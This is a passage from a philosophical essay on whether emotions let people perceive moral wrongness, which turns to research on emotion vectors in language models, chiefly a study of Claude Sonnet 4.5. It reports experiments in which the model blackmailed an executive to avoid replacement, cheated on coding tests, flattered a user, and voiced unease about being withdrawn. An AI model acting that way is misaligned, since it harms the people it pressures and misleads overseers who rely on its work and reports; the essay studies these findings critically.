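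The comparison with anger is less helpful when we ask how people learn to recognise wrongdoing. The guests have had many chances to learn what anger looks like, because angry people often say that they are angry. People can't learn in that way which acts are wrong, unless others tell them or they have some response of their own to start from. Audi suggests that children have such responses. A small child may be upset when a babysitter slaps her brother, in a way that she isn't when he cries just as hard over a stubbed toe, and her fear and aversion may develop into a sense of wrongdoing. This is plausible, but it begins with emotion. Even if adults perceive some wrongs calmly, they may be able to do so only because they once had emotional responses to similar acts.

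### Attention to morally relevant features

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, defend a more modest view, which requires only that people's attention tends to go to the features that make a moral difference, such as someone's wincing in pain. These features are not themselves moral, and nobody disputes that people can see them. Vance and Werner contrast this view with contentful moral perception, which Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, describes as the view that people can perceive moral properties in the same sense as they perceive tables and tigers.

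Lawrence Blum's example of two subway passengers shows the kind of skill they have in mind. One passenger is well aware that a woman near them is uncomfortable, while the other has seen her but isn't paying attention. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, agrees that trained attention would explain why good moral judges notice things that others miss, are more often right about what they notice, and can tell when a situation calls for moral assessment at all. In support of the second ability, he mentions experiments in which an arrow directs people's attention to part of a screen. People describe an object more accurately if it appears there than elsewhere.

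Vance and Werner say the evidence for their view is very strong. Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, replies that cognitive processes explain most of this evidence better than perceptual ones do. Her criticism is more about whether the skill should be called "perception" than about whether someone can exercise it calmly.

Hutton has two objections of his own. The first is that attention can't supply moral knowledge by itself. Some of the relevant facts can't be seen or heard. For instance, only someone who knows the code will recognise a politician's coded appeal to racists. More importantly, the attentive passenger has noticed only that a woman is uncomfortable. Hutton thinks the passenger needs some further awareness of value to conclude that she ought to offer her seat. This argument depends on the premise that non-moral beliefs never justify moral ones on their own, which *Is,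 Ought, and the Regress Argument* rejects. If that paper is right, noticing the discomfort may be enough to justify the conclusion.

The second objection concerns experiences that overturn a person's moral beliefs. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that, as Hutton reads him, sometimes justified capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, saw the head part from the body and heard it fall into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen. He already knew what a guillotine does. If the experience had only drawn his attention to these facts, we would expect him to have kept applying his theory to them. A defender of the attentional view might reply that he had never before appreciated how terrible they were, but appreciating this already involves evaluating them, which takes more than attention.

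Hutton thinks Tolstoy's new belief came from his horror, which presented the execution as wrong whatever his theory implied. Hutton also suggests that emotion explains the attentional skill. Emotions direct attention to their objects and hold it there, so people who have learnt to feel the right emotions will tend to notice the right things. Most people may acquire the skill this way, but it is probably not the only way. A lifeguard can learn from a manual what a drowning swimmer looks like, and she may spot one sooner if she isn't frightened.

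### Experiences that change people's minds

Hutton developed this argument, which appeals to changes of mind, in an earlier paper, *Moral Experience* (2022). He uses "moral experience" to mean whatever state people base a new moral belief on when they have neither inferred the belief nor grasped it by reason alone. He thinks these states are emotions, and he argues for this by varying an example of Richard Werner's (not the Werner who co-wrote with Vance).

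Fred is a utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. He has thought carefully about slavery and concluded that it would be justified in the few cases where its benefits were great enough. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, and gives up utilitarianism because he now finds it obvious that slavery is wrong. Hutton makes three observations about the case:

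1. Anyone like Fred would feel horror and anguish as he watched.
2. If we take away the emotion, the moral experience goes too. Barney has Fred's beliefs but doesn't share other people's feelings. He follows the plot and understands the characters, and we have no reason to expect that he would abandon his principles.
3. If we keep the emotion and take away the perception, the experience remains. Wilma reads the novel on which the series was based, and it changes her mind just as the series changed Fred's.

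A defender of moral perception could say that the emotion causes a further state, in which the person perceives slavery as wrong. Hutton replies that this further state would be redundant, because the emotion already presents slavery as wrong and people often base beliefs on their emotions. It is also hard to say what Wilma could be perceiving, since she sees only words on a page.

The argument makes it likely that emotion explains many changes of moral outlook, but it doesn't follow that emotion is responsible for moral recognition in general. Hutton chose Fred as an example because Fred's new belief conflicts with his principles, so he is unlikely to have inferred it from them. Most moral judgements, like the one about Colin, agree with principles the person already holds, so this reason for ruling out inference doesn't apply to them.

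The example also doesn't show that Fred's horror *justified* his change of mind. A skilful propaganda film could move a viewer just as deeply and persuade him that some group deserves to be enslaved. Because we already know that slavery is wrong, we think that Fred learnt something and that this viewer was misled. Hutton accepts that he hasn't given a full account of how emotions supply knowledge. He claims that if moral experience supplies knowledge, the experience is an emotion.

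### Emotion-enriched perception

In a later paper, *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton (2024) considers whether an emotion might change what a person sees. His example is George Orwell's essay "A Hanging", in which a prisoner on his way to the gallows steps aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that he then saw for the first time "the unspeakable wrongness" of cutting a life short.

Hutton's proposal relies on cognitive penetration, which he illustrates with sine-wave speech, a recording of a sentence that engineers have reduced to whistles. It sounds meaningless at first, but after hearing the original sentence people hear words in the whistles. Orwell's guilt might have affected his experience in a similar way:

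1. He saw that he and the others were about to kill a healthy man.
2. He felt guilty about it.
3. His guilt altered his visual experience, so that what they were doing looked wrong.
4. He came to believe that it was wrong.

If an earlier moral belief had altered Orwell's experience instead, he could not have learnt anything new from it. He would also have been like Jill, who took Jack's face as evidence of the anger she had read into it. Hutton thinks guilt avoids both problems. It can conflict with what Orwell believed, and he can be justified in feeling it without already having a justified moral belief. He needs only some non-moral information about what is happening and an emotional response that would be fitting if that information were accurate. He can acquire the disposition to respond this way through his upbringing.

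An upbringing can also instil the wrong disposition. Hutton imagines Katherine, who has no principle against homosexuality but feels outrage when she sees two men kissing, so that the kiss looks wrong to her. Her outrage responds to nothing that would make the kiss wrong, so neither the outrage nor the experience it produces supports her belief that the kiss is wrong.

Cowan objects that if Orwell's guilt is justified, it already supports his belief, and the altered experience adds nothing. Hutton replies that the experience might depend on a justified emotion even if emotions can't justify beliefs. If Deonna and Teroni are right that guilt is an attitude towards an act and doesn't represent the act as wrong, the altered experience would be the first state to present the killing to Orwell as wrong. This reply is coherent, but it helps only those who doubt that emotions justify beliefs directly.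 Hutton calls his theory a hypothesis and admits that his earlier view is simpler. He cites experiments in which emotion seems to change how things look, but notes that it may have changed only what the participants attended to.

### Calm recognition

Neither of Hutton's views fits Ruth's colleague well, since he reported no emotion. In the 2022 paper, Hutton considers the similar case of Mr Jaded, a teacher who always knows when a pupil is being rude. Rudeness used to make him angry, but now he sends pupils to the head without feeling anything he can detect. He can't state the principles behind his verdicts, and says only that he knows rudeness when he sees it.

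Hutton first suggests that Mr Jaded may have emotions he doesn't notice. In some experiments, psychologists showed people an emotive picture for about 25 milliseconds, followed by a neutral one. Many reported no feeling, but their bodies and behaviour suggested an emotion, and in some studies the hidden pictures affected how much they thought a drink was worth. Hutton points out that researchers could check whether Mr Jaded is similar by measuring his bodily reactions and brain activity. But this reply creates a problem for perceptualists. Tappolet doubts that unfelt emotions exist, and for Döring the evaluation is part of how an emotion feels. If people can recognise wrongness just as well through emotions they can't detect, it becomes doubtful that the feeling is what presents an act as wrong.

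Alternatively, Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded is making inferences, perhaps by applying principles he can't put into words or by comparing each new case with rude behaviour he remembers. Hutton thinks Mr Jaded probably formed these principles, or judged these earlier cases, when rudeness still made him angry. Emotion would then be the original source of his knowledge, although he no longer needs it.

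The inference reply is more convincing, because most people can recognise an offence they have met many times without feeling the emotion again. It also fits the theory of emotion-enriched perception. If rudeness still looks wrong to Mr Jaded, his earlier beliefs may now shape what he sees, and his earlier anger may justify them. However, the two replies together make it hard for any example to count against Hutton. Whenever someone judges calmly, Hutton can say that she has an emotion she can't detect or that she is drawing an inference. To test his view, we would need someone who had never felt the relevant emotions.

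### Self-evident principles

Rationalists think that Ruth's colleague didn't need emotion even in the past, because people can know the basic moral principles by thinking about them. W. D. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that some principles are self-evident, such as that we have duties to keep our promises and not to harm others. He meant that a mature person who has thought about them enough can see that they are true without proof, as she can with the axioms of arithmetic, even though they may not be obvious to everyone. Audi, who combines his theory of perception with this kind of rationalism, counts a truth as self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it.

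Particular verdicts then follow by inference. The colleague could have reasoned like this:

1. It is wrong to humiliate someone unless something justifies it.
2. Colin humiliated the junior.
3. Nothing justified it.
4. So Colin acted wrongly.

He knows the first premise by reflection and the second by observation. The third requires some judgement, since people's duties can conflict, and Ross didn't think it self-evident which duty prevails in a particular case. But nothing counted in Colin's favour, so the inference was easy. If rationalism is right, Ruth's indignation may have helped by drawing her attention to the junior, but it was not part of her evidence. Rationalism also answers the regress argument, because it gives the chain of moral reasons somewhere to end.

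Thinking carefully about a principle doesn't always lead people to the truth. Fred had thought carefully about slavery, and Gerald would probably say it is self-evident that servants owe their employers silence. A rationalist can answer that Gerald is merely convinced of this and doesn't understand it. But then she has to explain how to tell understanding from conviction, just as a perceptualist has to explain how to tell fitting emotions from unfitting ones. Neither can do so without relying on some moral judgements.

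Hutton argues that rationalists also can't explain Fred's change of mind, since he had already considered the principles and the series gave him no new ones. Nicholas Sturgeon had already suggested in 2002 that Fred must have unconsciously accepted principles that conflicted with utilitarianism, and that he changed his mind by resolving this contradiction. Hutton finds it uncharitable to suppose that everyone who changes their moral outlook had been contradicting themselves. But people often have conflicting beliefs without realising it, so Sturgeon's explanation seems at least possible.

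A person might also need feelings to understand the principles. Someone who had never felt ashamed or hurt might not know why humiliation is so bad. But this is different from needing to feel indignation at Colin. The colleague may know what the junior was going through because he was once humiliated himself, and work out the rest by reasoning.

### People with reduced emotion

Psychopathy is the condition philosophers most often discuss in this connection. People with it typically feel little guilt or empathy, and researchers have asked whether they can still tell right from wrong. Many studies use the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Most children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be all right with the teacher's permission.

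*A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (Blair, 1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and referred less often to the harm done to victims. Surprisingly, they treated both kinds of rule as moral rather than conventional, saying that breaking either would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to appear reformed and condemned everything because they couldn't tell which acts were worse.

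In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so the prisoners couldn't make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. In 2018 Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with people's moral decisions and 0.10 with their moral reasoning. The larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's moral decisions.

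These results count against the claim that people need normal emotions to make ordinary moral judgements, but they have less bearing on Barney. Hutton relies on a report that people like him, unless they have rules to apply, struggle to judge that an act would be wrong whatever an authority said. The prisoners may have had such rules, since anyone who grows up among other people hears that hitting is wrong. Barney differs from Fred in that he would not revise his principles after a moving experience, and none of these studies tested for that difference.

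Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, reduces guilt and compassion, though patients can still lose their tempers. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six patients with this damage, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In 13 of the scenarios, a person could prevent a greater harm by directly harming someone, for example by smothering a baby to save a group of people. The six patients approved of such acts more often than the other participants. They gave much the same answers as everyone else in eight easier scenarios, such as one in which a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

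Emotion therefore seems to affect judgement more in hard cases than in easy ones. The experiment can't show whether the patients were worse at judging the hard cases, because it has no independent standard for the correct answer. Singer would presumably say that they had lost a bias, while a perceptualist would say that they could no longer feel what was wrong with smothering a child.

The patients were also injured as adults, after decades of ordinary emotional life, so they could have been relying on what they learnt then, as Mr Jaded may be. People with psychopathy may never have felt much guilt or empathy, but they grew up among parents, teachers and other children who did. Their moral knowledge may have come from these people, in which case it doesn't show that anyone could have acquired it in a world without emotion.

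Growing up among people who feel may not be enough to recognise moral value either. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both came from stable homes and had normal intelligence, but their moral reasoning was poor, unlike that of most people who suffer such damage as adults. This suggests that emotion matters more for acquiring moral knowledge than for using it. But the study describes only two people, and their injuries also left them bad at learning from the consequences of their actions, which could explain the difference just as well.

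## Do language models have states that work like emotions?

A language model learns to predict text written by people with ordinary emotions, although it doesn't grow up among such people, as even the two patients with early brain damage did. Representing anger or fear helps a model predict what an angry customer or a frightened character will say next. A model might therefore acquire functional affect, meaning internal states that play part of the causal role of emotion, whether or not the model feels anything.

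The most detailed investigation so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the most capable models. The details may differ in the newer models Anthropic has since released.

### Extracting an emotion vector

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this activity, so that the numbers shift in a characteristic pattern whenever the concept is relevant. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted theirs in four steps:

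1. They chose 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "indignant" and "smug". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student facing an accusation of plagiarism. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
2. The model then read the stories while the researchers recorded its activity, starting from the 50th word or word-piece, by which point the emotion should be clear.
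3. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. What remains is whatever distinguishes, say, the indignant stories from emotional stories in general.
4. They removed the patterns that explained half of the variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, since these had nothing to do with emotion.

The vector for an emotion is *a* − *m* with any part along the neutral patterns removed, where *a* is the average activity for that emotion and *m* is the average for all 171 emotions. The vector counts as active when the model's current activity points in a similar direction.

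Steering means adding such a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5 per cent of the activity's usual size. When the researchers asked how an unspecified man felt, the model normally described him as frustrated and defeated. When they steered it towards "happy", it described his wide smile.

### What the vectors respond to

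The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user felt great, had no more pain and wanted more pills. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user was equally cheerful. This difference emerged only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context.

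The vectors also vary in a similar way to human emotions, which differ mainly in valence (how positive or negative they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors varied most. The main one accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran from panic to joy. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it had a correlation of 0.81 with valence. The next direction accounted for 15 per cent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal.

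The researchers don't find this surprising and treat it as a check that the vectors mean what they should, because even a much simpler statistical model of the emotion words might show the same pattern. Text contains plenty of evidence that grief is closer to sadness than to joy, and a system can learn this without having anything like grief.

### Preferences

A representation of fear could exist in the network without affecting what the model does. To test whether the vectors had any effect, the researchers listed 64 activities and had the model choose between pairs of them. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which rank chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

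The "blissful" vector tended to be more active for activities the model preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector for activities it avoided (−0.74). But "blissful" was more active for boring work, which scored only 1159, than for being trusted with something important.

The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The vectors most strongly correlated with preference also changed it the most.

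Steering can therefore change what the model chooses, but it may do so partly by confusing the model. When the researchers steered it towards "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in these experiments, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about brightening someone's day. Some of the steered activities may have gained points because the model no longer recognised what they were.

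### The request about gamblers

The vectors are also active in more realistic conversations. In one, a user asked how to maximise engagement among a mobile game's young, low-income players who spent heavily on features that depended on chance. The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning about the request, including where it listed how such features would exploit people who could least afford them. The vector's activity fell somewhat when the model refused, and further when it offered to help with something else.

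A decent person might well be angry at the same request. But the example doesn't show that the vector helped cause the refusal, let alone that the model perceived a wrong. The researchers chose the example from the transcripts with the most "angry" activity, out of more than 6,000, and they report no steering experiment on it.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misconduct are better evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, because they used much weaker steering. In one, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that a new system would soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. The experiment used an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test and never blackmailed Kyle.

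In another experiment, the model had to write programs that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task was to add up a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, so a program could pass with a shortcut formula that would give wrong totals for other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

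| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with equally strong steering towards it.

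Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so negative emotions don't always make the model behave worse. Weak steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. We would expect roughly the same effects in a person, because anger can spoil a plan and nervousness can hold someone back.

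The effect of steering didn't always show in what the model wrote. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm" on the adding task, its output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards "desperate", its reasoning stayed composed, with no visible sign of desperation. It wrote that most of the lists were evenly spaced, and produced a program that checked about ten numbers before applying the formula. Hutton suggested looking for Mr Jaded's undetected emotions by measuring his brain activity. With a language model, researchers can also alter its internal activity and see what changes.

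Steering the model with the "loving" vector increased sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One user believed that his paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that he was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. With strong steering towards "loving", it told him that he had a gift. Steering towards "happy" or "calm" also increased sycophancy, even though "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. Steering away from any of the three made the model harsher.

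### Whose emotions are they?

The vectors are not specific to Claude, so these results don't by themselves show that Claude becomes desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local, meaning they represent whichever emotion matters most to the text the model is reading or about to write. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when it reasoned about what would happen to Alex.

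The researchers looked for vectors specific to the Assistant, the character the model plays when it talks to users. They extracted new vectors from dialogues in which a person and an AI felt different emotions, and found one set for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. But both sets stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

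The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state, like the sadness of someone who has just had terrible news and is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They trained a classifier to detect which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learnt quirks of the training dialogues.

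Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of the Assistant, but they don't conclude that none exists. The model might encode such a state in a way that their methods can't detect. The model can also look back at earlier text, so an Assistant that sounds worried throughout a conversation may not be in one continuous state of worry. The model could be activating the same concept again for each new word.

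### Emotions that a speaker hides

The search for hidden emotions did produce one clear result, vectors for deflected emotion. These are active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker isn't showing. The researchers extracted them from dialogues like one in which Cameron, who is desperate for money and has just missed a promotion, calmly tells a colleague that the person who got it will do well.

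Steering suggests that such a vector represents the act of covering up an emotion, rather than what Cameron secretly feels. In one example, David owes Jack $30,000 and Jack has threatened to kill him. When steered towards deflected fear, the model had David insist that he wasn't afraid of anything. The vector for deflected anger was active while the model wrote its politely worded blackmail email to Kyle, yet steering with deflection vectors had little effect on how often it blackmailed him. If the vector had represented hidden anger, steering with it would probably have had more effect.

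The same vector was active when users insulted the model and it answered calmly. It wasn't active when users described an injustice, such as someone deliberately running over a dog and laughing, because the model didn't hide its negative reaction.

### Before and after post-training

To find out where the vectors come from, the researchers compared the finished model with the version that had only been pre-trained. The vectors were active in similar ways in both, which suggests that the model acquired them by learning to predict human writing. Post-training made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before the Assistant's replies, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90), so post-training seems to have changed the Assistant's general tone more than its reactions to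 particular situations.

The model's answers changed too. When a user asked how it felt that Anthropic might withdraw it from service, the earlier version said it would accept the decision. The finished version said there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. The two versions had similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that the finished one liked the harmful ones less.

### Other models

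Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so they have looked for emotion vectors in models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original procedure as closely as possible on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without post-training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The main direction of variation again correlated with human ratings of valence, at 0.72. A correlation of 0.67 with arousal appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count that result as replicated.

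In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layer, the correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83. The correlations with arousal never rose above 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, but reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma.

Valence therefore seems to be a general feature of how language models represent emotion. But a model needs very little processing to represent it. Before processing a sentence, a model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each word or word-piece. Hollowell found that vectors made from these lists alone had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence, which supports the original researchers' remark that the pattern was unsurprising.

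Neither of these replications tested steering, but two other papers did. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters, though it also had odd side effects, such as making one multilingual model produce Chinese text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered a model between joy and anger. Three raters who didn't know the direction of steering all agreed on how the tone had changed, but when steered towards anger, the model produced mostly garbled swearing.

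Changing how often a model cheats or blackmails someone is much more significant than changing its tone. Hollowell surveyed eight recent papers and found that none had reproduced the full original procedure, so the findings about misconduct seem to rest on a single study by the company that made the model.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They say that this doesn't imply any feeling. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust explains this usage by comparing it with memory. People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it experiences remembering.

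Rust also thinks that these states help Claude solve problems. Her example is a programming session in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model noticed how much of its computing allowance it had used, and it resolved to be efficient. But in that case the researchers only saw the vector's activity and the resolution occur together, so they can't tell whether one led to the other.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, agree that an emotion needn't involve a body or a feeling. (James would have disagreed, since he thought emotions were the awareness of bodily changes.) But they think emotions have two functions. They find mixed evidence that Claude's vectors perform these functions, and conclude that it isn't enough to show functional emotions.

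One function of emotions is to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something like this, but think human emotions are more variable. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, and a large review of brain-imaging studies found no consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. To them, a single stable "afraid" vector looks more like a representation of the concept of fear than like fear itself.

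The brain evidence is the weaker part of their case. They say that emotions can exist in any physical form that does the right job, and they are willing to attribute fear to a whole group of people under threat. If so, it shouldn't matter that Claude's patterns are more consistent than a brain's. Each vector is also an average over 1,200 stories, which could hide a lot of variation between stories.

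The other function is to reorganise how the mind works. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows to the threat, she decides faster, she remembers frightening details better, and she is ready to run. These changes last until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of the fear, not just its effects. In their view, Claude's vectors only influence what it writes next, as any other information in the conversation would. For example, Claude will suggest different recipes if a user mentions that she is vegetarian, but we wouldn't call that an emotion.

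This is a serious objection, but it goes further than the evidence. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test for this. Language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. It depends on the model's activity, so an emotion vector could change it. Goldenberg and Gross also count changes in how likely a person is to act in certain ways as part of an emotion, and the rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent looks like such a change. Their objection is stronger about persistence, because Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting state and didn't find one.

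### Rival explanations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually go with it. In Claude's stories about desperation, one man's rent cheque has bounced again, and another is about to lose six years of research. The "desperate" vector might therefore represent having little time and no good options. Steering with it would then make the model process its task as though it were in that situation, which might lead it to cheat without anything like an emotion.

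The original researchers checked that the vectors don't carry over particular events from the stories. When they steered the model and asked what had just happened, it didn't make up an event such as a bounced cheque. But this doesn't rule out a more general representation of being cornered. A perceptualist might reply that fear can't be completely separate from a representation of the situation, because fear presents a situation as dangerous.

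Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes a related criticism of research on valence. Williams accepts that models have internal states that affect their behaviour, but argues that the experiments don't distinguish functional pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgements, attributions of feeling to someone else, or role-play.

In a study that Williams examines, Ren and colleagues (2026) put pairs of conversations into a model's input as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They tested 56 models, and the larger ones answered more consistently. In 42 of the models, the answers correlated on average at 0.47 with ratings that the model gave to each conversation separately. But a model could answer consistently by working out which conversation an assistant would have enjoyed more, much as a reader can tell which of two chapters is happier for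 the heroine.

Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find its way through a maze, rewarding it for reaching some squares and penalizing it for reaching others. This avoids the problem with the heroine, since the good and bad results follow from the model's own moves. But a state that tracks these results might only be an expectation of reward.

Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors should not be dismissed as role-play. The model does all its work for users by playing the Assistant, so whatever influences the character also influences what the system does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. This influence on behaviour is a good reason to study the vectors to predict what the model will do, but a weaker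 reason to say that it has emotions, because an actor can play a desperate man convincingly without being desperate.

### Experiments that could settle more

To convince Goldenberg and Gross, researchers would have to find sustained changes in several kinds of processing at once. They could try the following:

1. Put the model in a frightening situation, such as a simulated power station with a failing safety system, without any steering.
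2. Give it an unrelated task and measure whether it attends more to words that suggest a threat, reasons more briefly before it acts, and recalls threatening details more accurately.
3. Suppress the "afraid" vector and see whether these changes disappear together.
4. Resolve the danger and see whether they fade.

The second step measures the length of the reasoning because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it can decide faster only by writing less beforehand. If the changes appeared together, lasted as long as the danger and depended on the same internal state, it would be hard to argue that the model had only a concept of fear.

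Recalcitrant emotions could help test the situational explanation. Researchers could extract one vector from stories about people who stay calm in real danger, and another from stories about people who, like Ruth on her flight, are afraid although they know they are safe. If only the first vector produced the changes, the model would be responding to danger. If the second also did, the changes would be harder to explain without something that works like fear.

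## Could functional affect let an AI perceive value?

A language model could have something that works like fear and still learn nothing about danger from it. Jane's fear of the puppy is a real emotion, but it reflects a bite from years ago. To give an AI access to value, a state would have to do what perceptualists think emotions do when all goes well. Tappolet's version of the theory suggests four conditions:

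1. The state is about an evaluative property, as fear is about danger.
2. It can be fitting or unfitting, depending on whether its object has that property.
3. It is not merely the system's own judgement, so the two can conflict.
4. Beliefs that the system bases on it have prima facie justification.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a transcript of Ruth's meeting and its "indignant" vector becomes active. The conditions help us decide whether this activity could do for the assistant what indignation does for Ruth.

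### What the vector is about

If the vector is about injustice, something must make it so. According to tracking theories, a state represents whatever reliably causes it, provided that the state's function is to respond to that thing. Prinz applies such a theory to emotions, comparing them to a fuzz-buster, a device that beeps when police radar is near (quoted in Ballard 2024, *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*). The beep represents radar because radar reliably causes it and the manufacturer built the device to detect radar. Prinz thinks that each emotion registers its own pattern of bodily changes and represents whatever reliably causes that pattern, such as danger or loss.

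It is unclear what reliably activates the "indignant" vector. Texts about injustice usually include people who are angry about it, so the vector could be responding to either the injustice or the anger. To tell which, researchers would need texts in which the anger doesn't match the injustice, such as one where a woman cheerfully describes a pay scheme that cheats her, and another where a man rages at a waiter who has done nothing wrong. In the similar overdose test, the user was cheerful, but the "terrified" vector became more active as the dose rose. This is some evidence that the vector responds to danger as well as to frightened people, though the activity may only have reflected the alarmed reply the model was about to write.

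The vector's function is also unclear. Pre-training probably gave it the function of indicating what an indignant person would write, and injustice matters to that function only because it makes people indignant. Post-training could add the function of responding to exploitation if developers reward a model for refusing to help exploit people and the vector contributes to those refusals, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

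The vector may also be less specific than its name suggests. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on 14 models with matched pairs of phrases, classed as moral, normative or descriptive. Adding a "stance" direction made the models evaluate both phrases in a pair more favourably, whatever the pair's class. The increase was typically 70 to 150 per cent of the original gap between the two phrases. A vector that makes Colin's conduct look worse might likewise make everything look worse. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on labels. It compares vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with vectors for utilitarianism, and reports that they are interchangeable.

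If Deonna and Teroni are right that emotions are attitudes, then to be angry with Colin a model would need a distinctive way of processing information about him, which Grzankowski calls representing someone *as having wronged* you. Researchers who look for a representation of injustice may therefore be looking for the wrong thing. Goldenberg and Gross note that anger makes people more sensitive to norm violations, so an angry model should be quicker to notice Colin's next offence.

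### The arbitrary-link argument

Ballard thinks that Prinz's theory makes the link between an emotion and its value arbitrary. His argument goes roughly like this:

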